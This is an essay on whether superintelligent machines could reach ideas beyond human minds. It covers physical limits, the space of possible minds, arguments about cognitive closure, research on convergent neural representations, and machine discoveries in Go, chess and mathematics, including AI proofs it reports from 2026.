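In chess, computers have used up most of the room above human performance. The best programs are rated about 750 points above the highest rating any person has reached. That gap would give them odds of roughly 75 to 1, although programs and people are rated in separate competitions, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable. Most experts think perfect play leads to a draw. If so, a superintelligence would rarely beat today's best programs from the usual starting position, because they seldom make a losing mistake.

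Weather forecasting has more room, but each further day costs more than the last. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. The extra warning a forecaster gains from better measurements is then:

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

With measurements a thousand times as accurate, errors could double about ten more times before the forecast became useless, which would take 20 more days. A millionfold improvement would add only 40 days. The real gains are probably smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that nobody will be able to forecast day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes much more than two weeks ahead. A superintelligence could get closer to that limit than people do, and do it more cheaply, but couldn't predict whether it will rain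 on a given afternoon next year.

Some problems have exact answers that take too long to find. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites another estimate by Lloyd, that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. That isn't enough to try every string of 400 binary digits, so no intelligence will solve a problem that has no better method than trying them all.

Such limits often matter less than they seem to. They usually apply to the worst cases, and most practical problems don't need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famously hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. For larger problems, ordinary programs routinely find routes within a few per cent of the shortest. This also leaves a superintelligence little room to improve on them, since a route that is 2% too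 long can't be shortened by more than 2%.

Researchers also haven't proved most of the supposed limits. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how quickly the time needed to solve certain hard problems must grow as the problems get larger. A superintelligence might find shortcuts that experts believe don't exist.

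### Waiting for the world

A mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human still has to wait for experiments. Suppose researchers spend ten years on a medical project, four of them thinking and six growing cells and following patients. If a machine did the thinking a million times as fast, that part would take about two minutes. The project would still take six years, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a machine, and that the machine might cope by being very small or by living in a simulation.

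Better judgement can save more time than greater speed. If only one of ten drugs works and a laboratory tests them one after another, a year each, finding the right one will take 5.5 years on average. A researcher who could tell in advance which drug would work would need only one year. A machine could also run many experiments at once, or replace some of them with simulations. But simulations of a living body, an economy or the weather aren't yet accurate enough to replace observation, and building things takes time, energy and materials.

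Some facts cannot be known because the evidence no longer exists. If nothing in the world today depends on what a particular Roman soldier ate one morning, no amount of thought can recover it. No mind can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The limits they list include the speed of light and questions no algorithm can answer. They caution that these general limits seldom settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing or simulating a complete human brain, is possible. In medicine, for example, no known law of physics prevents treatment from becoming much better than what doctors can do now, but nobody can calculate how much improvement is possible.

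## Whether some ideas are beyond human minds

Even if medicine could become far better than it is, doctors might or might not be able to understand the improved version. Harris's phrase for what lies ahead, the "horizon of cognition", leaves this open. It could refer to at least three things:

- **Undiscovered knowledge:** facts and theories that people could find and understand but haven't yet.
- **Faster or larger thinking:** ideas that a person could work out in principle, but not within a human lifetime or with a human memory.
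- **Closed thoughts:** ideas that no human mind could have, however much time it had.

Hardly anyone doubts that some knowledge is undiscovered, but this doesn't support the argument for machine minds beyond human cognition. In 1900 nearly all of quantum mechanics was still undiscovered, and people found it. Just as much would remain to be discovered if machines never became cleverer than people. The argument needs machines that think faster or on a larger scale than people, so that they can reach ideas people can't reach in practice. Thoughts that are closed to human minds even in principle would also be enough, but the argument doesn't require them.

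Harris seems to have had both in mind. His example of 20,000 years of work in a week is about speed, but he also said that machines would explore the spectrum of intelligence in ways people can't imagine.

### The space of possible minds

If some thoughts are closed to people, other kinds of mind might still have them. The set of all ways a cognitive system could be built is usually called the space of possible minds, a name that comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. Human minds are one small part of this space. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, also includes every animal mind, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

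Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed classifying systems by what each can and can't do, starting with devices as simple as thermostats. According to an extract in Ball (2022), he expected the result to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", with many gaps and extremes. That is a problem for Harris's placement of minds on a line from the chicken to von Neumann, because a mind, perhaps an octopus's, could be very different from ours without being above or below it.

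In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people ask what "AIs" will want or do as if AIs were a single species, when two AI designs might differ from each other more than either differs from a human. He considered only the minds that a trillion bits can specify. Those bits can be set in 2 to the power of a trillion ways, so he concluded that a claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

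### What the size of the space proves

There are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits, so 1,000 bits already allow about 10³⁰¹ programs, and the minds of eight billion people fill a negligible part of any such space. The size of the space does not by itself show that it contains much better minds.

Most of those programs do nothing useful, however, and many of the rest duplicate one another, since anyone can turn one program into a million by adding instructions that never run. More importantly, even a very large set of programs can include none that does much better than a method we already have. Merge sort, for example, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons to put 1,000 names in order. The names can start in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and each comparison can at best halve the number still possible. Any method that works by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes need at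 least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, which is about 8,530. So none of Yudkowsky's trillion-bit programs can sort by comparing pairs and improve on merge sort's guarantee by more than 5%.

A better mind might also be possible but too hard to find. For comparison, exactly one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys opens a file locked with a 256-bit key, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Training is much more efficient than guessing because it builds on small improvements, but it needs a starting point, which for current models is human writing.

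The space of possible minds is large, so we have little reason to expect every capable mind to resemble ours. But its size doesn't show that some minds are much better than ours. The case for that has to rest mainly on the limits that skull size, food supply and slow nerves place on brains.

### Problems and mysteries

In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. His favourite example is a rat in a maze, which can learn to turn right at every second junction but can never learn to turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks such limits come from the same built-in structure that makes learning possible. A child can learn a language from a few years of scattered examples because the child's mind considers only certain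 kinds of grammar, which puts other kinds out of reach.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can't grasp it with the ways it has of forming concepts. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a person might be able to grasp something a monkey can't. McGinn compares this to perception, where each species perceives some properties of the world and misses others, which nobody finds mysterious.

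McGinn's main example is the link between consciousness and the brain. People find experiences only through introspection, and neurons only by observing brains. He argues that neither method can provide the concept that would connect the two, and that theorising from what we observe doesn't provide it either. He thinks the link is an ordinary natural property of brains, which another kind of mind might find easy to understand.

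The comparison with animals is the strongest part of the case that some ideas are beyond human minds. Every other species has limits on what it can understand, and it would be odd if evolution had removed all such limits from humans alone. The example of consciousness is weaker, because a few centuries of failing to explain it don't show that humans never could, and nobody could confirm that an explanation is beyond human minds by producing it.

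The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, also accuse McGinn of conflating two limits. People may be unable to *represent* the true theory of something, or they may be able to represent it but never find it intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments support only the second limit. For example, nobody can picture a particle that takes two routes at once, but physicists can write down quantum mechanics, calculate with it and use it to build lasers.

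If notation lets people use ideas they can't picture, it might also let them use some of a superintelligence's discoveries without being able to picture them.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity".

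The first step is the identity reading of Harris's first premise, which is the least secure of the three. The second is better supported, since a person with enough time and paper could carry out any algorithm.

The astronomer Martin Rees believes that, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, humans may be unable to understand something that extraterrestrials with the right brain hardware can. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replied that this hardware could only be some kind of computer. He argued that engineers could build a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, and a person fitted with it would have the missing ability.

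Patel also asked whether the fifth or so of American adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks that, brain damage aside, they lack software, meaning ideas and interests they could in principle acquire. He also guesses that someone who could rewire an ape's brain neuron by neuron could install a human mind in it.

That guess hurts his argument more than it helps. If an ape's brain is also universal hardware, then universal hardware isn't enough for understanding quantum mechanics, since no ape understands it. The software has to be universal too. Deutsch believes human software is, because he agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that all explanatory knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. This process rules out no idea in advance, but people make guesses out of concepts they already have, so they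 may never come near some of the ideas it could propose. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor makes the related objection that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so they may be stuck with some concepts they were born with.

### The argument from tractability

The standard reply to Deutsch is that a person could in principle follow a machine's thinking, but that doing so would take too long. Suppose the machine's thinking takes 10¹⁵ steps per second, roughly Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. A person who carried out one step per second, without sleeping, would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to follow one second of it.

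A person who carries out every step of a computation might understand nothing about it. As in Searle's Chinese room, following the steps of a process doesn't require knowing what it is about. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion remarks that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute an enormous function by hand without being able to tell themselves any story about the result. Understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to reason further with it.

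Deutsch would likely answer that tools supply the speed and the memory. People have been thinking with tools since they invented writing, and he expects any technology that speeds up machine thought to speed up human thought as well. He would also deny that understanding requires following every step. A good explanation is short, and someone who has it can skip the steps. Meteorologists, for example, can't trace the billions of operations in a weather simulation, but they know what a cold front is.

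This is a fair point where a short explanation exists, but sometimes none is known. In 2016 three computer scientists, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, settled a question about whole numbers that had been open since the 1980s. They showed that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue includes three numbers of the same colour with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A schoolchild can understand the statement, but the computer's proof took up 200 terabytes, and a person reading one character a second would need about six million years to finish it. People know that the theorem is true, but nobody can say why it first becomes true at 7,825. Someone may yet find a simple reason. If none exists, a mind that could hold the whole proof at once would understand something that people can only take on trust.

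Tools don't obviously close that gap. Einstein supposedly said that his pencil and he were cleverer than he was, and the same LessWrong discussion points out that this attributes the cleverness to the pair. The pencil worked for Einstein because the important results went back into his head. If the tool is a superintelligence that returns only "yes, it's true", the tool has done the understanding. A person whose brain merged seamlessly with hardware might keep up with the machines, but that person's mind would also be far beyond present human cognition.

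Even if Deutsch is right, his view does not refute the three-premise argument. He allows that minds can differ in speed and memory, and the second meaning of the horizon requires only those differences. His view challenges the more dramatic idea that machines would be to people as people are to ants, permanently and regardless of what people did.

### Do capable minds converge?

Deutsch holds that all thinkers create knowledge in basically the same way, so we should be able to understand a superintelligence, though it would think faster than we do. Yudkowsky thinks it may be thoroughly strange, because capable minds can lie anywhere in an enormous space of possible minds. Researchers can test a small part of this disagreement by looking inside neural networks.

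A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. We can treat the list as a position in space, where inputs that the network handles similarly lie close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learned from pictures or from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things, much as networks receive only pictures or text.

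They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which things occur together, and the best such network gives two things *a* and *b* this similarity, apart from a constant:

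similarity = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

P(*a*) is how often *a* occurs, and P(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together. If clouds appear in 2% of scenes and rain in 1%, chance alone would put them together in 0.02%. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 25 and the similarity is high. If every event in the world produces exactly one distinct picture and one distinct sentence, the frequencies are the same in both, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences will learn the same similarities.

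The real world isn't like that. As Huh and colleagues admit, no picture shows that someone believes in freedom of speech.

### Measuring similarity between models

Two networks' lists of numbers can't be compared directly, because they may differ in length and the same position may stand for different things. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they find the 10 others that a vision model places nearest to it, and for its caption, the 10 others that a language model places nearest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Identical lists score 1, and chance would give about 0.01.

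Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the best score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

Several later results favour some kind of convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares nearly sixty scientific models and finds substantial agreement about small molecules, even between models that take different kinds of input. On matter unlike their training data, however, the models grouped by architecture, as we would expect if each had fallen back on the biases of its own design. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tests models of electrical brain recordings from six people watching a television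 series. The better models were more alike, but the larger ones weren't consistently so. Whether the better models also came to resemble language or vision models depended on the measure.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways that measures of similarity can make bigger models look more alike by chance. Bigger models often represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which increases chance similarity on some measures. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Comparing two 10-layer models gives 100 chances of a lucky match, while comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600.

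To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each was paired with the wrong picture, recalculated the best match about 200 times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data would normally produce. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. More capable language models were therefore more similar to vision models in which things they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

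*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. It joins all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. The number of shared links also rose with the models' capacity, but the trend flattened when the links had to be of similar length as well. On both accounts, models come to agree on which items are related, but not on a common scale for the distances between them.

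The most damaging criticism, from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) in *Back into Plato's Cave*, is that 1,024 pictures are too few. If a set contains only a handful of cars, any two models will pick the same ones as a car's nearest neighbours because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the drop isn't just a side effect of having more pictures.

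Only agreement about broad categories survived. The score held steady if the neighbourhood grew with the set so that it always covered 1% of the items. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. They were more capable on tests of reasoning but no closer to vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* likens the two kinds of model to animals with different perceptual worlds, such as ticks, which sense warmth, and bats, which rely on echoes. This analogy summarizes the results better than a single Platonic ideal does, though it may overstate the difference, given how much the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026)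 argues that the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

These findings may not extend to minds in general, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what was worth recording. The models may therefore be converging on a human view of the world. Huh and colleagues themselves mention a similar bias, since developers often set out to imitate human thought, which could make AI systems look alike "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". A fairer test would need capable systems that had learned without human data, but the best-known examples, such as AlphaZero, play board games.

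Huh and colleagues expect models to get closer to the shared representation as they grow. If they are right, the most capable minds will resemble one another, but this would not bring them back within human reach. The representation they share could be as far from human thought as quantum mechanics is from an ape's.

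## What machines have found beyond human knowledge

Machines have found strong moves and proofs that no person had found. These discoveries are a more direct test of whether some ideas are beyond human minds, because we can check whether people understood each one afterwards. The first examples came from board games.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals avoided such moves early in a game because they seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained to predict human moves, put the probability that a human would play this one at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search of the likely continuations favoured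 it.

People can find unlikely moves too. Lee won the fourth game with one that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from the rules alone in 2017 and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. During training it arrived at many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, but later dropped some of them for variations that people didn't play. People had therefore discovered much of what there is to know about Go but had got some of it wrong.

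Professional Go players then changed how they played. Many had considered it a mistake to invade a corner early in the game, but strong programs did it often, and it became common among people too. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook people. Players also tried more new moves, and their new moves were better than before.

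Since a player can copy a move without knowing why it works, better play doesn't prove that people had grasped the programs' ideas.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Also in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. In the network's representations of chess positions, the team looked for combinations of numbers that were consistently higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. They treated each combination as a possible concept and filtered the candidates in two ways:

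- **Novelty:** they kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did.
- **Teachability:** they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions of the same kind.

Four leading grandmasters then looked for the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the new positions, improving by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each test had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain was about one extra move.

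There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect strange answers. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans can't learn, because the teachability filter removed the concepts that were hardest to pass on. It does suggest that people could learn, from a few examples, some ideas they had missed in centuries of chess.

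### What the programs missed

Strong Go programs turned out to lack some knowledge that beginners have. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program lost to amateurs, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was far better than any person.

The attacking program won mainly by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Developers later trained programs to resist the attack, but researchers found new attacks that beat those programs too.

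A beginner can see that the ring is in danger, so KataGo's concept of a surrounded group was less general than a beginner's, even though it was good enough to beat every professional in normal play. This supports Tooby's view that a more intelligent system need not know everything a less intelligent one knows.

### The mathematics of 2026

In August 2026 it was still hard to tell whether AI had sped up mathematics. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of public records, checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that had been solved with AI that year. The review called this weak evidence of acceleration. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

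On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

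OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts and repaired 14 others. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms. The kernel can't check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to compare the two.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about waves. A wave can focus sharply at one moment but can't stay sharply focused everywhere for long, and the conjecture gives the exact limit. Mathematicians already knew that a proof would settle two other central problems in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. People had proved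 its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula gives roughly how many primes lie below any number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is at most about √*x*. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had already limited the error to about *x*^(7/8), the first bound of this kind. For the roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error to about 10⁷⁰, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10⁴⁰.

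djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The count also answers the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a fast search might stumble on. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

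### Old ideas or new ones

A mathematical problem can stay open for decades even if solving it takes no new idea. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom thought modern techniques Erdős didn't know could settle many of the more obscure ones. A machine that can apply every known technique could solve such problems by trying each technique until one works.

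Several of the 2026 results rely more on existing human work than their fame suggests. The manuscript with the *x*^(7/8) bound describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving this bound without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The work on Navier–Stokes also drew on human research. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described his own progress with Alpöge hours before OpenAI's announcement. That progress built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

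Reusing a known idea can still be creative. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". People already knew the trick and both problems, but nobody had applied the trick to them.

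The best candidate for a new idea is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is intractable. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a way of spreading a solution over many symbols so that a checker can detect mistakes by reading only a few. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the standard ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her calling it "alien craziness". She thought another proof might exist that uses a more natural code.

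These are first reactions, most of them from within a few days of the release, and a proof that looks alien at first may turn out to be a known idea in unfamiliar notation.

### Whether people can follow the proofs

The day after OpenAI's release, according to Aaronson, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs, partly because they were badly written. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games manuscript impossible to read without AI, because it scattered related claims across the text and cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. When she asked one of OpenAI's models what a central component was for, it put together an answer from several parts of the manuscript.

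The Riemann proof is harder to follow. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, had about two million lines in 2025. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof a day later. Andrew Sutherland of MIT put the chance of an error at about zero, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026).

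Alpöge said a written version of the proof was 60,000 pages long, after first joking that it was more than 250,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A mathematician who read ten pages every working day would need about 24 years to finish it. But Alpöge made the proof longer on purpose and thinks most of it is unnecessary, so its length is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are.

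For now, people know that the hypothesis is true, but as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, also quoted there, wants mathematicians to care less about being first to a proof and more about digesting proofs, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Human proofs have often gone through this process. The first proof of a deep theorem can run to hundreds of pages, and later mathematicians may find one that fits in a lecture course.

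A rival manuscript suggests that the Riemann hypothesis may have been within human reach. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Masullo starts from a formula that the French mathematician Alain Connes proved in 1998 for any finite number of primes, and tries to extend it to all of them. Vakil had planned another year of expert review, and experts were still checking the proof in late November. If it holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was undiscovered knowledge, not a closed thought. Even if it fails, there may be a shorter proof that people could have found.

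De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something nobody can understand isn't a proof, because a proof has to be shareable and give people insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but the Lean code still establishes that the statement is true, whatever we call it. If no human-readable proof existed, that would support the third premise, since machines would have reached a truth in a way that people could not.

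Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the proof may be to mathematics what AlphaGo's move 37 was to Go. Go players could learn from that move by trying similar ones against each other and seeing who won. Mathematicians may take longer to learn from the proof because they can't absorb it by copying it.

### The argument for an abstraction barrier

None of this settles whether machines can form fundamentally new concepts. According to the abstraction barrier hypothesis, systems trained on human concepts can't. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Lerchner, who bases it on his view that only a conscious agent can turn physical reality into symbols, but it doesn't require that view. Language models learn from text, where people have already divided the world into things like forces, genes and prices. A model can combine these concepts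 faster than anyone and remember more of them, so its superhuman results might come entirely from speed and memory.

Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but the only scientific knowledge in it predated Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

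A model trained only on text from 1680 would probably not arrive at general relativity, but a scholar who spent a lifetime in a library in 1680 would not have either. People took 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to Einstein's theory, and they needed telescopes, laboratories and many thousands of researchers. The thought experiment gives the model only the books, so its failure would show that text from 1680 is not enough, and might show nothing about the kind of mind reading it.

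Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, in which developers train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most of what Einstein needed was already available by 1911, including the geometry of curved spaces and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

### Models trained on old text

Too little text survives for anyone to run the pre-Newtonian experiment as described. The main collection of transcribed English books from before 1700 has about 60,000 titles and somewhat over a billion words, while large language models train on more than ten trillion fragments of text.

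Later cut-off dates are more practical. In 2025, researchers in Zurich described a family of models with four billion weights, trained from scratch on 80 billion fragments of historical text. One model's training text ended in 1913. The researchers built the models to help historians study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to look for discoveries.

Such models could test the barrier, but only a success would be informative. Eighty billion fragments is less than 1% of what a leading model trains on, and a model of that size can't do research-level physics even when trained on modern textbooks. A failure to find relativity would therefore most likely mean that the model was too weak. Before accepting a success, researchers would have to rule out leaks, such as a modern preface in a scan of an old book.

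### Whether new theorems break the barrier

How strongly the 2026 results count against the hypothesis depends on what "fundamentally new" means. On a strict reading, a concept is fundamentally new only if nobody could define it in terms of existing ones. No theorem could then introduce such a concept, since everything in a Lean proof comes down to a few axioms and definitions built on them. But by that standard Newton didn't form a fundamentally new concept either, since mathematicians can define calculus in terms of sets and whole numbers. So even if machines can't form fundamentally new concepts in this sense, that is no reason to expect them to fall behind people.

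In a looser sense, a concept is new if it is useful and nobody had formed it before. Moshkovitz's "bizarre code" and some of the ideas that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero appear to qualify. AlphaZero is the clearer case because it was trained without any human games. A language model that writes a proof has been trained on most published mathematics, so it is hard to be sure that nobody had the idea first.

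A defender of the barrier can still point out that people supplied the basic symbols in every case. AlphaZero started with a board of 64 squares and six kinds of pieces, and Lean started with its axioms. Nature doesn't come with a list of basic parts. Before Newton could relate force to acceleration, someone had to decide that force was worth measuring. This is the strongest version of the hypothesis, and no theorem can refute it, because mathematicians and their machines don't work from raw observations.

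### Discovery from raw data

To get past this version of the barrier, a machine would have to start from measurements such as video or sensor readings, find quantities in them that nobody had defined, and use those quantities to predict things it hadn't seen. Researchers have tried parts of this on systems people already understand, where they can check the answer.

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data on the motions of the Sun, planets and major moons. They then searched for a simple equation that matched what the network had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravity. However, they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it started with the concept of force and only the formula for gravity remained to be found.

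In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The equations that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to predict orbits without finding anything like the law of gravity. Similarly, Kepler described planetary orbits accurately about 70 years before Newton explained them.

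A program built by Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues came closest to finding new concepts. In 2022 they gave it videos of moving objects, without telling it what to measure, and had it work out how many numbers it needed to predict the next frames. For a double pendulum, one arm swinging from the end of another, the correct number is four: the angle and rotation speed of each arm. The program estimated about 4.7, and a version limited to four numbers predicted the motion well. Two of those numbers roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and other known quantities but found no match.

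A machine can form its own variables from raw video, and people may be unable to recognise them even when the video shows only a pair of swinging sticks. But physicists had understood that kind of motion for centuries. A convincing case of discovery beyond human knowledge would involve a system that nobody has a good theory of, and the new variables would also have to work outside the conditions in which the machine found them, as Newton's concept of force works for both apples and moons.

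Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine would have to confirm such quantities by experiment, so the speed of experiments, rather than the speed of chips, might limit progress beyond human concepts. But they think a large group of systems might still become superintelligent even if the barrier held for each individual system.
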